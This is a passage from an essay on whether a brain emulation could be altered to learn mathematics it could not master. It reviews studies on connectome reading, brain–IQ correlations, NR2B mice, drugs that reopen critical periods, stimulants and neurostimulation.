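It is less obvious that complete access would lead to understanding. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a computer chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple II and other early home computers. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) describes the study. Enthusiasts had mapped all of the chip's roughly 3,510 transistors and every connection between them, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

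The researchers disabled transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study patients with brain damage. Disabling some transistors stopped one game but left another working. These were general-purpose parts that one game happened to use and another didn't, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that one of them was specific to *Donkey Kong*. The researchers also looked for transistors that respond to particular conditions, and found some that resembled neurons in the visual system. They then traced which transistors' activity predicted that of others. According to Seol, none of these methods identified the chip's main parts, such as the unit that does arithmetic and the one that decodes instructions.

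This bears more directly on the historian than missing neuropeptides do, because here nothing was missing. It supports Hanson's comparison of a brain to an old program that runs perfectly but that nobody can rewrite. Byrnes could reply that Jonas and Kording didn't try to guess the chip's purpose and check the guess. Someone who knows what an adding circuit looks like can search for one. Seol similarly concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

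Disabling parts worked well in the fly, where Shiu and colleagues silenced simulated neurons. They also identified the known members of the antenna-cleaning circuit from only its inputs and outputs. The method may work better in the fly than in a chip because a fly's feeding circuit has one main job, so the neurons it can't work without probably belong to it. A chip uses the same few parts for every program. If a human brain uses the same machinery for history and mathematics, it may be more like the chip, and silencing neurons in a mathematician's emulation might mostly identify the ones anybody needs to read a line of symbols.

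A more basic problem is that the operator has to remove parts until an ability goes away to find out what it depends on, and the historian's copy already can't do university mathematics. She could look for neurons whose removal makes the copy better at it, but that won't help if the copy lacks something it needs.

### A bird's song and other memories

Learned content is harder to read from wiring than the circuits that all healthy animals of a species share, because it differs from one animal to the next and there is no textbook diagram to compare it with. A male zebra finch is a good test case because he learns one song when young and sings it almost identically for the rest of his life. In a brain area called HVC, certain neurons each fire one short burst at a fixed moment in the song, so together they act as the song's clock.

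Seung has suggested reading the order of those bursts from a dead bird's connectome. If each group of neurons triggers the next, the connections should form a chain. For example, if C connects to A, A to D, and D to B, the neurons must fire in the order C, A, D, B. Real neurons have many more connections, and if B also connects to C, the chain becomes a loop with no clear starting point. A researcher would need to distinguish the connections that drive the song's sequence from those that don't.

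Kornfeld and colleagues examined the wiring of HVC with electron microscopes in 2017. Near their cell bodies, the timing neurons connected almost entirely to inhibitory neurons. Further away, they connected mostly to excitatory neurons, about half of which were other timing neurons. This is compatible with a long chain running through the area, but the study found only the usual pattern of connections and did not read out any bird's song. Even the full sequence would give only the timing. To know which notes the bird sang, a researcher would also have to trace the connections to the muscles of its vocal organ and know how those muscles shape the sound.

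For most memories, researchers have less to start from. They know that the finch's song is a sequence and roughly where to look for it, but the historian's memory of a bad mathematics teacher may be spread across many regions. A living brain recalls a memory when a cue sets off the right activity, and an emulation could do the same, so asking the copy about the teacher would be much easier than finding the memory in the wiring.

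Neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone could read a memory from a static map of a brain, even in principle. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 300 of them. Roughly 70 per cent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but respondents did not agree on which physical features matter or how fine a scan would have to be. The typical estimate of the chance of extracting any long-term memory at all from a static snapshot of a brain's structure was about 40 per cent, and it was about the same for making a working emulation from a preserved brain.

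These are opinions about something nobody has done, and the respondents may have had different things in mind. Some may have imagined reading a rat's fear of a certain tone, and others a person's memories of childhood. Still, they rated reading memories and copying a brain about equally, which is surprising because copying a brain without understanding it is supposed to be easier. Perhaps they assumed that anyone with a working emulation could ask it what it remembers.

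That would also be the sensible way to look for gaps in the historian's schooling. If she never properly learned fractions, her connectome lacks a good memory of them, so there is no faulty memory for an expert to find.

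## Comparing brains to find what makes people able

An expert who can't find the gap by studying the historian's brain alone could compare it with the brains of people who passed the course. According to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, people in Europe and Russia were collecting the brains of dead scientists and artists in the 1830s, and studied them closely but learned little about talent. Researchers can now scan thousands of living people. They have found real differences, but most are too small to reveal much about any one brain.

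### Brain size and test scores

People with larger brains tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests. Researchers express this as a correlation, $r$, which is 1 when two measurements rise together in a straight line and 0 when they show no such trend. The first study of this link to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) reports that later estimates fell to 0.37, 0.29 and then 0.24 as samples grew.

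Journals prefer to publish strong results, so Nave and colleagues registered their analysis in advance. They used scans of 13,608 British adults over forty who had taken a two-minute, 13-question reasoning test. After they adjusted for sex, age, height and ancestry, the correlation between brain volume and test score was 0.19. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two IQ points. They estimate that a more reliable test would have raised the correlation to about 0.25. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* mentions doubts about whether such a short test is a valid measure by itself. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a later analysis of 18,426 people from the same British project, which found a correlation of 0.276.

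Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 194 samples with more than 26,000 people to estimate the correlation between brain volume and IQ. They analysed the data in many ways to see how much the result depended on the method. The most extreme choices gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.37, but most reasonable ones gave a figure in the mid-0.20s. Their own estimate is 0.24.

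Squaring the correlation, as with the mouse synapses, shows how little it explains:

$$r^2 = 0.24^2 \approx 0.058.$$

Brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. If you guessed an IQ of 100 for everybody, your typical error would be 15 points, the standard deviation of IQ scores. Knowing each person's brain volume would reduce that error to $15\sqrt{1-0.058}$, or about 14.6 points. If you picked two people at random and bet that the one with the larger brain had the higher score, you would win about 58 per cent of the time.

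Even that small link may not mean that extra volume makes people more able. Men in Nave and colleagues' sample had much larger brains than women on average, but both did about equally well on the tests, so other features of the brain may make up for size. Education might also enlarge the brain, or people with larger brains might have gone to better schools. An operator who added 100 cubic centimetres of brain to the historian's copy would have no good reason to expect even the two-point gain.

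### Thousands of brains for one small correlation

Brain volume is a crude measure, and looking at particular regions and the links between them might work better. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, tested this with three collections of brain scans from about 50,000 people in total. They measured how thick the cortex was at each point and how closely the activity of different regions rose and fell together while people rested, then correlated these features with scores for cognitive ability and mental health.

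In the main sample of 3,928 children aged nine and ten, the median correlation was 0.01. Only one in a hundred correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that was replicated in a second group of children was 0.16. Smaller studies had often reported correlations above 0.2.

Sampling error explains much of the difference. When the true correlation is close to zero, the margin of error at 99 per cent confidence is roughly

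$$\frac{2.6}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of people. For 25 people, about the usual size of a brain-imaging study, this is 0.52, which matches what Marek and colleagues found when they drew small groups from their data. A true correlation of 0.06 could easily appear as 0.4, or as −0.3. Getting the margin down to 0.06 takes about 1,900 people, and more if researchers test many features at once. Marek and colleagues calculated that a study of this kind that corrects for the number of tests would need 9,500 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06.

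Small studies also tend to overstate correlations. A weak correlation in 25 people can't pass the usual test of significance, so the results that do pass, and that journals publish, are mostly ones that chance has inflated.

Predictions that combine many features work better than those based on a single link. In Marek and colleagues' data, the pattern of links across the whole brain predicted a measure of acquired knowledge with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best single link. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that studies using such combinations can give repeatable results without thousands of people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, argue that better study design also makes results more repeatable. An engineer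 still couldn't tell from either point which links to change. Even with about 2,000 children, the weights of particular features in Marek and colleagues' models varied from one sample to the next.

### Neurons from living patients

The important differences may be too fine for MRI to detect. Researchers rarely get to look closer, but surgeons treating epilepsy or tumours sometimes have to remove healthy tissue from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, to reach the diseased part underneath. In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018) collected this tissue from 46 patients who had taken IQ tests.

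The researchers traced as many branches as they could of 72 neurons from 25 of the patients. People with higher IQs tended to have neurons with longer dendrites, or input branches (correlation 0.51). In computer models built from the traced shapes, the neurons with the longest dendrites could time their spikes to follow inputs that changed 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones could follow only up to about 200.

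Recordings from 129 neurons in live tissue from 31 patients were partly consistent with this. A neuron's spikes rise more slowly when it fires rapidly. In patients with IQs above 100, spikes during rapid firing rose at 84 per cent of the speed of the first spike, compared with 74 per cent in the other patients. The first spikes rose equally fast in both groups.

This is more useful to an engineer than a finding about brain size, because it includes an explanation of how the feature might help. But the study had only 25 people, so by the standard formula the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.14 and 0.75. The typical patient contributed only two neurons, all the neurons came from one part of the brain, and nearly all the patients were taking epilepsy drugs. Goriounova and colleagues found no sign that the length of the illness or the patient's age explained the result,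 but they couldn't rule out that years of demanding thought had lengthened the dendrites. *What single neurons can tell us*, a commentary on the study, points out that features of single neurons explain only a minority of the variation in IQ.

The table applies the earlier arithmetic to each of these correlations, as if every test were scored like an IQ test.

| Feature | Correlation | Variation explained | Typical error in guessing a score | Chance that the higher of two people on the feature scores higher |
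|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0% | 15.0 points | 50% |
| Median feature in Marek and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.01% | 15.0 points | 50% |
| Best single feature in Marek and colleagues | 0.16 | 2.6% | 14.8 points | 55% |
| Brain volume | 0.24 | 5.8% | 14.6 points | 58% |
| Whole pattern of links in Marek and colleagues | 0.39 | 15% | 13.8 points | 63% |
| Dendrite length in 25 patients | 0.51 | 26% | 12.9 points | 67% |

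Even if the dendrite result is exactly right, predictions based on it would typically be off by almost 13 points. All of these findings are also correlations with general tests, and the historian might do well on those.

### Aptitude or the traces of training

Even if a comparison found a clear difference between the brains of mathematicians and other people, that difference might have let the mathematicians learn mathematics, or it might have resulted from twenty years of doing it. Copying a result of training would give the historian at most a skill, not an aptitude for mathematics.

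The best-known case is London's taxi drivers, who have to memorise about 25,000 streets to qualify, which usually takes three or four years. Earlier scans had shown that drivers have a larger posterior hippocampus, the rear part of a region involved in memory and navigation, but couldn't show whether it had grown. Woollett and Maguire (2011) therefore scanned 79 trainees at the start of their training, along with 31 people who weren't training. Of the trainees, 39 qualified, and 20 of the others returned for a second scan. The posterior hippocampus had grown only in those who qualified. The groups had not differed at the start, either in the hippocampus or on memory tests.

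So a researcher who had scanned only qualified drivers might have mistaken a result of learning for a talent. But the study doesn't show that anyone could have qualified. Nobody assigned trainees at random to pass or fail, and those who passed had studied about twice as many hours a week. Woollett and Maguire suggest that they may also have had brains that change more readily, a difference that might not show up in a scan before training. Qualifying also had a downside, since the new drivers did worse than the comparison group at recalling a complicated drawing.

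Golestani, Price and Scott (2011) found signs of both training and predisposition when they compared 17 phoneticians, who transcribe the exact sounds of speech, with 16 other people. Part of a frontal region involved in speech was larger in phoneticians with more years of practice, as would be expected if practice enlarges it. The phoneticians were also more likely than the others to have an extra or divided fold in the left auditory cortex. These folds were unrelated to years of practice and are thought to form before birth, so they probably preceded the training.

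That argument is clever, but it depends on single scans of 33 people. It also concerns who becomes a phonetician, and people without the extra fold might still be able to learn the job. Those with it may, for example, find speech sounds more interesting.

Supekar and colleagues (2013) studied a problem much closer to the historian's. They scanned 24 children aged eight and nine, then gave them eight weeks of one-to-one arithmetic tutoring. All of the children improved, but the gains ranged from 8 to 198 per cent. Children with a larger right hippocampus, and with stronger links between the hippocampus and certain other regions, gained more. Their IQ, working memory and earlier mathematics scores did not predict how much they gained.

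The scans came before the tutoring, so the tutoring can't have caused the differences they showed, but seven or eight years of earlier learning might have. The sample is also about the size at which Marek and colleagues found that correlations could be off by 0.5 in either direction. They say that studies which intervene tend to find larger and more reliable effects, but here the researchers intervened only on the children's arithmetic, so the link between the hippocampus and the gains is still a comparison between children. It needs testing in a much larger group. Even if it holds up, a result about eight-year-olds learning arithmetic may not apply to the historian, who is forty and stuck on university mathematics.

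### What a library of emulations would change

A library of emulations made from many people would remove some of these difficulties. The operator could measure every neuron and synapse in each brain instead of a few hundred regions, and could repeat measurements without scanner noise. In the three datasets that Marek and colleagues used, measurements of the links between regions were only moderately consistent when researchers measured the same person twice.

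But seeing more detail would make chance matches much more common. Suppose the library holds ten people who passed the mathematics course and ten who failed, and a program compares 100 trillion features of their brains. There are 184,756 ways to divide twenty people into two groups of ten, so a feature unrelated to mathematics has a 1 in 184,756 chance of being higher in all ten who passed than in all ten who failed. About 540 million features would meet that test by chance.

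It is also unclear what the program would compare. Individual neurons can be matched from one worm to the next, but no neuron in the historian's cortex has a known counterpart in a mathematician's. The program would have to use broader features, such as the average strength of connections between two types of cell in a given area. With only 10,000 of these, a perfect match by luck would be unlikely. But the comparison would miss anything that depends on exactly which neurons connect, which may include most of what a mathematician has learned.

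A thousand copies of the historian share one childhood and one set of genes, so they count as one person in a study of how people differ. If the features that matter have effects as small as most of those Marek and colleagues found, the library would need thousands of separate people, each of whom had agreed to a scan that destroys the brain.

Copies are much more useful for separating aptitude from training. The operator could save every brain in the library, give a copy of each the same mathematics course, and save the copy again afterwards. Comparing a copy's two files would show what had changed during the course. Differences between the first files of those who passed and those who failed would be possible sources of aptitude. Woollett and Maguire could not return their trainees to the first day, but the operator could restore a failed copy from its first file and give it another teacher,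 to see whether the result depended on the brain or the lessons.

Then she could change a feature directly. If Goriounova and colleagues are right about dendrites, lengthening them in a copy should let its neurons follow faster inputs, and she could check whether the copy also reasons better. This would test whether longer dendrites cause better reasoning, which none of the scans described so far can do. The copy might fail to improve even if longer dendrites help a brain that grew up with them, because a brain that has spent forty years adjusting to shorter ones may be unable to use the change.

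### A score is not a design

Some knowledge can help someone choose between brains but not improve one. For example, the folds in the phoneticians' auditory cortex might help an employer guess who would do well as a phonetician, but giving an emulation an extra fold would probably do nothing. A network model's behavior depends on which neurons connect, how strongly and with what delay, and moving the neurons into a different shape doesn't by itself change any of these. If the fold goes with better hearing for speech, presumably the same developmental process produced both.

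Tsvi Benson-Tilsen draws this distinction for genes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay that argues for creating people of exceptional intelligence. Geneticists look for small differences in DNA that go with higher test scores, and add them up:

$$S = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \cdots + b_kx_k,$$

where each $x$ is the number of copies of a particular variant that a person carries, and each $b$ is the variant's estimated effect. Benson-Tilsen says that such scores already explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. They are a form of knowledge about capable brains that people can use for choosing between genomes, but not for building a brain from scratch.

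Selection can have a large effect even when the score is a weak predictor. Benson-Tilsen cautiously estimates the correlation between score and IQ at a third. He calculates that if someone could produce a genome ten standard deviations above average on the score, the resulting person would be about 3.3 standard deviations above average in IQ, or 50 points. This calculation assumes that the genetic effects keep adding up in combinations far more extreme than any yet seen. The method also relies on a pregnancy and a childhood to turn the genome into a brain, so nobody has to understand how that happens.

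The historian can't use that method, because she has already grown up. Benson-Tilsen expects much less from editing the genes of adults, partly because many of the relevant genes are no longer active and periods of easy learning have ended. He classes brain emulation among the methods where we would have to "figure it out ourselves", helped by the ability to test one version of a component against another. Somebody with a good way to score brains could pick the best person to scan for a job in mathematics, which would add a mathematician to the library but wouldn't make the historian any better at mathematics.

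The difficulty of finding what makes people able depends partly on how much people differ. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern asks whether turning an average emulated brain into a particular person would take as much information as the average brain itself, or far less. If it took far less, engineers might scan one brain in great detail and train copies of it for different specialties. Otherwise, they might have to start with someone already close to what they wanted.

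He leans towards far less. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of the brain's spiking neurons would take about 8,000 terabytes. The psychologist Thomas Landauer tested how quickly people take in and forget words and pictures, and estimated that a person gains only about 1.4 billion bits of memory in seventy years. That would fit in 175 megabytes, and the model is about 46 million times as large. The genetic differences between people are also small. Stored as changes to a reference genome, one person's DNA takes up about 125 megabytes, and perhaps only a few with better compression. Yet genetic differences account for about half of the variation, on average, across the thousands of traits that twin studies have measured.

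Landauer's figure probably leaves out a good deal, since it covers only what people can recall or recognise in a test, and not skills like the historian's knack for structuring a chapter. But if Gwern is right that the whole difference between her and a mathematician would fit on a cheap memory stick, that would encourage anyone hoping that a small set of changes could help her, though it would not show them where to make the changes. A difference with a short description can still consist of small adjustments at billions of synapses, and the genetic part of it took effect through decades of growth.

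## Altering how readily the brain learns

The operator might not have to find those adjustments herself. Students learn without knowing which of their synapses to change. They go to lectures and do the exercises, and the slow rules adjust the synapses. So she could alter a general setting of those rules, such as how much a synapse strengthens each time its neurons fire together, and then send the historian's copy back to the mathematics course.

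### What a better learner would gain

Changing a setting involves far fewer numbers than rewriting connection strengths by hand. The learning rate $\eta$ in Hebb's rule is one number, or perhaps a few hundred if it varies by brain area and type of synapse. The operator would still need some of the structure-to-capability map to know which setting was limiting the copy's learning and how far she could safely move it. But the copy could learn mathematics from a lecturer, so she would not have to write that knowledge into the connections herself.

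Learning faster is worth less to an emulation than to a living person. If doubling $\eta$ only halves the number of lessons, the operator could get the same result by running the copy for twice as long. A setting matters more if it raises the level at which the copy stops improving. Suppose that in each month of study the copy learns a fraction $r$ of the mathematics it doesn't know and forgets a fraction $f$ of what it does. The share of the course that it knows will settle at

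$$k = \frac{r}{r+f}.$$

If $r$ is 0.2 and $f$ is 0.3, a copy that starts from nothing never gets past 40 per cent. Doubling $r$ raises that limit to 57 per cent, which might be a pass. That would be expansion, because ordinary study could never have got the copy there. But new learning can overwrite old, and if doubling $r$ also doubled $f$, the limit would stay at 40 per cent.

### Mice with better memories

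In 1999 the neurobiologist Joe Tsien and his colleagues changed how readily mice learn by adding extra copies of a single gene, NR2B. They named the strain Doogie, after a teenage genius on television, according to Scientific American's *Making Smart Mice*. The mice remembered objects for longer than ordinary mice and did better on several other tests of learning and memory.

The gene makes part of the NMDA receptor, a channel found at many synapses. The channel opens only when the sending neuron releases the chemical glutamate and the receiving neuron is already active. Calcium then flows in and sets off the reactions that strengthen the synapse. The receptor therefore does roughly what the product $s_i s_j$ does in Hebb's rule. It also seems necessary for some learning. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes 1980s experiments in which blocking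 the receptor impaired animals' spatial learning.

Receptors that contain NR2B are more common in young brains, and they stay open for longer. A simple way to model this is to let the strengthening depend on the delay $d$ between the two neurons' signals:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, e^{-d/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ measures how long the receptor stays ready. For signals 100 milliseconds apart, raising $\tau$ from 50 to 100 milliseconds increases the strengthening from $0.14\eta$ to $0.37\eta$. A brain with the longer setting can connect events that it would otherwise have treated as separate. It will also connect more events that happened close together by accident.

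Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009) extended the result to rats in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*. *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* describes a working memory test in which mice had to remember which arm of a maze they had just visited and choose the other one. Mice with extra NR2B did no better than ordinary mice during training, but after a one-minute delay they chose correctly 75 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for ordinary mice. After three minutes the scores were 64 per cent and 50 per cent, the second of which is no better than guessing. A longer working memory could help the historian's copy read a proof, but remembering one turn in a maze is a much simpler task than remembering three definitions and an assumption.

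By 2009, researchers had improved learning and memory in mice by altering more than 30 different genes. Most of these mice also showed stronger long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses after bursts of activity. Many of the mice had carried the altered gene since before birth, whereas the historian's copy would get its new setting after forty years with the old one. The review *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* describes a closer parallel, in which mice carried a gene that experimenters could switch on when they chose. The gene blocked calcineurin, an enzyme that restrains the strengthening of synapses, and the mice then did better at recognising objects and finding their way around.

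Ordinary mice can also learn all of these tasks, so this is a case of deepening an existing ability. The results are good evidence that a small change to the slow rules can improve memory in a mammal. They don't show whether a comparable change would let a person learn a subject she had been unable to learn, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent experiment in mice would be.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, found that the NR2B mice had a drawback alongside their better memory: they reacted more strongly than other mice to injury and inflammation, though normally to brief pain. The extra receptors were active in two forebrain areas involved in pain, but not in the spinal cord. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports that a second line of the mice reacted similarly, which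 makes it less likely that the effect came from where the gene happened to land in the first line's DNA.

An operator could avoid some of this by changing the receptors only in a few chosen areas and leaving the pain areas alone. This would work only if the copy's synapses include NMDA receptors, or at least a parameter that serves the same function as $\tau$. If the builders fitted a simpler rule to the historian's synapses, there might be no such parameter to adjust.

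Stronger potentiation doesn't always improve memory, either. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning* compares mice with several versions of the receptor. Memory improved in mice whose synapses strengthened more but could still weaken normally, and got worse in those whose synapses strengthened more but were less able to weaken. The proposed explanation is that a brain has to weaken connections between neurons whose activity is unrelated, so that they don't obscure the useful ones. An operator who increased synaptic strengthening in an emulated brain might therefore make it learn less well, unless she also accounted for weakening.

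### Reopening critical periods

If the historian missed a critical period for something that mathematics needs, one kind of learning may have almost completely stopped in the copy. Young mice that have had company on one type of bedding come to prefer that bedding, but adult mice mostly don't. *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that adult male mice could learn the preference again two days after one dose of a psychedelic drug. Drugs with longer effects in people generally kept the period open longer in mice. The table includes the group's earlier results for MDMA.

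| Drug | Effects in people last | Learning in adult mice |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Present at 2 days, gone by 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 3 to 6 hours | Present at 2 weeks, gone by 3 weeks |
| MDMA | 3 to 6 hours | Present at 2 weeks, gone by 4 weeks |
| LSD | 8 to 10 hours | Present at 3 weeks, gone by 4 weeks |
| Ibogaine | 36 to 72 hours | Still present at 4 weeks |

Nardou and colleagues recorded from neurons in slices of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, to see what had changed. The drugs had not changed the ordinary signals at synapses there, but the hormone oxytocin could once again weaken those synapses, which it couldn't do in untreated adults. Neuroscientists call a change in how readily synapses change "metaplasticity". In terms of the equations, the drugs seem to have altered the slow rule for $w$ but not $w$ itself, which is what the operator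 hopes to do.

The effect was also fairly specific. The drugs didn't change how strongly mice learned to seek cocaine, and MDMA restored a kind of learning that adults had lost but gave young mice no advantage over other young mice. If the historian has trouble with mathematics because a similar learning period has closed, reopening it might be enough, but a mouse's preference for bedding is very weak evidence about learning algebra.

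Restoring a child's plasticity may also come too late for some abilities. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* considers giving adults the signalling molecules that make children learn easily, but warns that some learning windows may close because the brain has pruned long-range connections that it can't regrow. An emulation of a forty-year-old could therefore have a child's plasticity and still lack the connections that some abilities need.

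The human evidence comes mainly from a small trial of absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. About one person in ten thousand has it, usually after starting music lessons before the age of six. In *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch*, Gervain, Vines and colleagues (2013) gave young men either a placebo or valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Valproate blocks an enzyme that alters which genes a cell can use and so helps limit plasticity. Drugs that block this enzyme had allowed adult mice to recover from amblyopia, a visual impairment that begins early in life, and to learn new preferences for sounds.

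In the second week of treatment, the men watched a training video for about ten minutes a day. It taught them to match six notes to first names such as Sarah and David. They then heard 18 piano tones and gave the name for each. Random guessing would produce 3 correct answers on average. The 12 men on placebo averaged 3.50 and the 11 on valproate averaged 5.09.

A few weeks later, 18 of the original 24 men swapped treatments and learned six new notes. This time the valproate group averaged 2.75 and the placebo group 3.33, and neither did better than chance. Gervain and colleagues suggest that the names from the first round interfered with the new ones. That is possible, but the only positive result still comes from 23 people whose ability was not tested beforehand. The trial was also less blind than planned, since 17 of the 18 men who finished it guessed correctly which treatment was the drug,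 mostly from side effects such as drowsiness.

Even if the effect is real, it is small. The score of 5.09 out of 18 is 28 per cent, and Gervain and colleagues report that people without absolute pitch usually name between 10 and 40 per cent of notes, while people who have it name at least 70 per cent. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* makes the same objection, and argues that some adults can learn the ability through intensive training alone. Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, have also trained adults without relying on a drug. If they are right, a skill that seemed a clear example of one adults can no longer learn may only require better training, and the historian should perhaps try that before anyone adjusts her copy.

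These results are also hard to apply to an emulation. Valproate acts on gene regulation, and Nardou and colleagues found signs that the psychedelics work through the extracellular matrix, a mesh of molecules that surrounds cells. Builders in a hurry would probably leave out both, because neither seems to matter much for thinking from one second to the next. Their copy would have nothing for a simulated drug to act on, so the operator would have to change the plasticity rule directly. The experiments would then be evidence that some such change exists, but she could not learn from them what it is.

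### Stimulants and electrical stimulation

Students who take stimulants before an exam hope to adjust their brains to perform better. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested the stimulants methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil on 40 healthy adults. Each participant took each drug and a placebo, at least a week apart, and then worked on knapsack problems, in which the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible sets, so it helps to search systematically.

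The drugs made people try harder. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and moved more items in and out of the knapsack with both. But each move achieved less. People were no more likely to find the best answer, and the value of the sets they chose fell slightly. Those whose moves were above average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to more random choices, starting with the first full knapsack each person put together.

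This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to make a clever copy cleverer. But the study tested a single dose, and people solved the problems without being told whether they were right, so it didn't measure learning. Other research is slightly more encouraging. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate improve learning in healthy people, mainly when there is a delay before the test, which suggests that the drugs help the brain store what it has taken in. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a pooled analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but no significant effect on attention or planning. In the formula for $k$, better storage means a lower $f$, which raises the ceiling just as a higher $r$ does. And if the copy's main problem is that it stops studying after ten minutes, more persistence might be worth some loss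 of quality.

The experiment closest to the historian's case used electrical brain stimulation. In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) taught arithmetic to 72 young adults for half an hour a day over five days. Some problems required applying a new procedure, and others only memorising answers. During the training, a third of the participants received a weak, randomly varying current over the front of the brain, a third received it further back, over the parietal cortex, and the rest received a sham treatment.

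Stimulation at the front made people faster on problems that required a procedure but had no reliable effect on memorised answers. Stimulation at the back had no reliable effect on either. In the sham group, people with stronger links between their frontal and parietal regions before training were faster. Frontal stimulation mainly helped people with weak links, who did as well as or better than those with strong ones. But it seems to have harmed people whose links strengthened over the five days while their levels of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, fell. They did worse than similar people who received no current.

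One explanation Zacharopoulos and colleagues favour is that random noise can help a weak signal cross a threshold. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 1, and the current adds or subtracts 0.2 at random. A signal of 0.9, which never triggered the neuron before, now triggers it half the time, while a signal of 1.1, which always triggered it, now fails half the time. This would fit a treatment that helps people with weak signals and hinders people with strong ones, though nobody has shown that this happened in the volunteers' brains.

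It isn't clear that the current changed learning. The researchers measured how quickly people gave correct answers during training. In the fitted model, the frontal group started about half a second faster than the sham group, which took about three seconds, and if anything the gap narrowed over the five days. That looks more like working faster than learning faster. The researchers suspect that the current improved attention. They found no reliable change in GABA, in glutamate or in the links between regions, and they didn't test how long the benefit lasted.

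Whatever the mechanism, the best setting evidently differs from person to person. *Human neuronal excitation/inhibition balance explains and predicts neurostimulation induced learning benefits* also links the benefit to the state of each person's brain before stimulation. The operator would therefore have to measure the historian's copy instead of applying a published setting, but measuring is easy in software. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* expresses doubt that magnetic stimulation, a related technique, could do more than remove whatever keeps people from performing at their best, though that might be enough for the historian.

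### Why evolution might have left it alone

If one gene can improve a mouse's memory, it is odd that mice don't already have the better version. If evolution could have made some change to human brains and didn't, the change probably wouldn't have helped our ancestors reproduce. So if intelligence did help them reproduce, any simple change that increases intelligence should either have a drawback or be one that evolution couldn't reach. The *Overview* calls this Algernon's law, a name that recalls the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", whose artificially raised intelligence doesn't last. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg call a similar argument the evolutionary optimality challenge.

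The evidence fits the law quite well. The NR2B mice suffered more from inflammation. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically, while stimulating another did the opposite. *The Noonan Syndrome-linked Raf1L613V mutation drives increased glial number* (Holter, Hewitt and colleagues, 2019) reports better learning in mice with a mutation linked to a developmental disorder in people. But it is hard to see what would count against the law. When a smart mouse seems healthy, one can always say that its warm, safe cage hides a harm that would show up in a field. The discovery of more than 30 helpful mutations could mean that improvements are easy to find or that their drawbacks are easy to miss.

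Some of those drawbacks wouldn't matter to an emulation. Doubling the brain's energy use would have been a serious burden for a hungry ancestor, but for a copy it would just add to the electricity bill. A bigger head makes birth more dangerous, which is irrelevant to software. The operator's goals also differ from what evolution selects for. She would accept a change that made the historian's copy slower to notice a predator, or one that would have left the historian with fewer children. Engineers can also make several changes at once, whereas evolution has to reach the same result through a series of steps, each of which must be able to survive.

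The law is also about improving on what evolution has settled on, whereas the historian only wants to do what many people already can. Her difficulty may come from rare harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed, or from an accident of development, and evolution chose neither for its benefits. There is also no reason to think that evolution ever tuned human brains for real analysis. So Algernon's law is a fairly weak objection to raising her to the level of an ordinary mathematics student, but a much stronger one to making her better than anyone who has ever lived.

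Moving a brain to a computer could remove limits set by food supply or skull size, but it won't help if a learning setting has stayed low because a higher one makes the brain forget.

### Keeping the history while learning the mathematics

Suppose that each experience which uses a synapse moves its strength a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards whatever value $x$ would suit that experience:

$$w(t+1) = (1-\eta)\,w(t) + \eta\,x(t).$$

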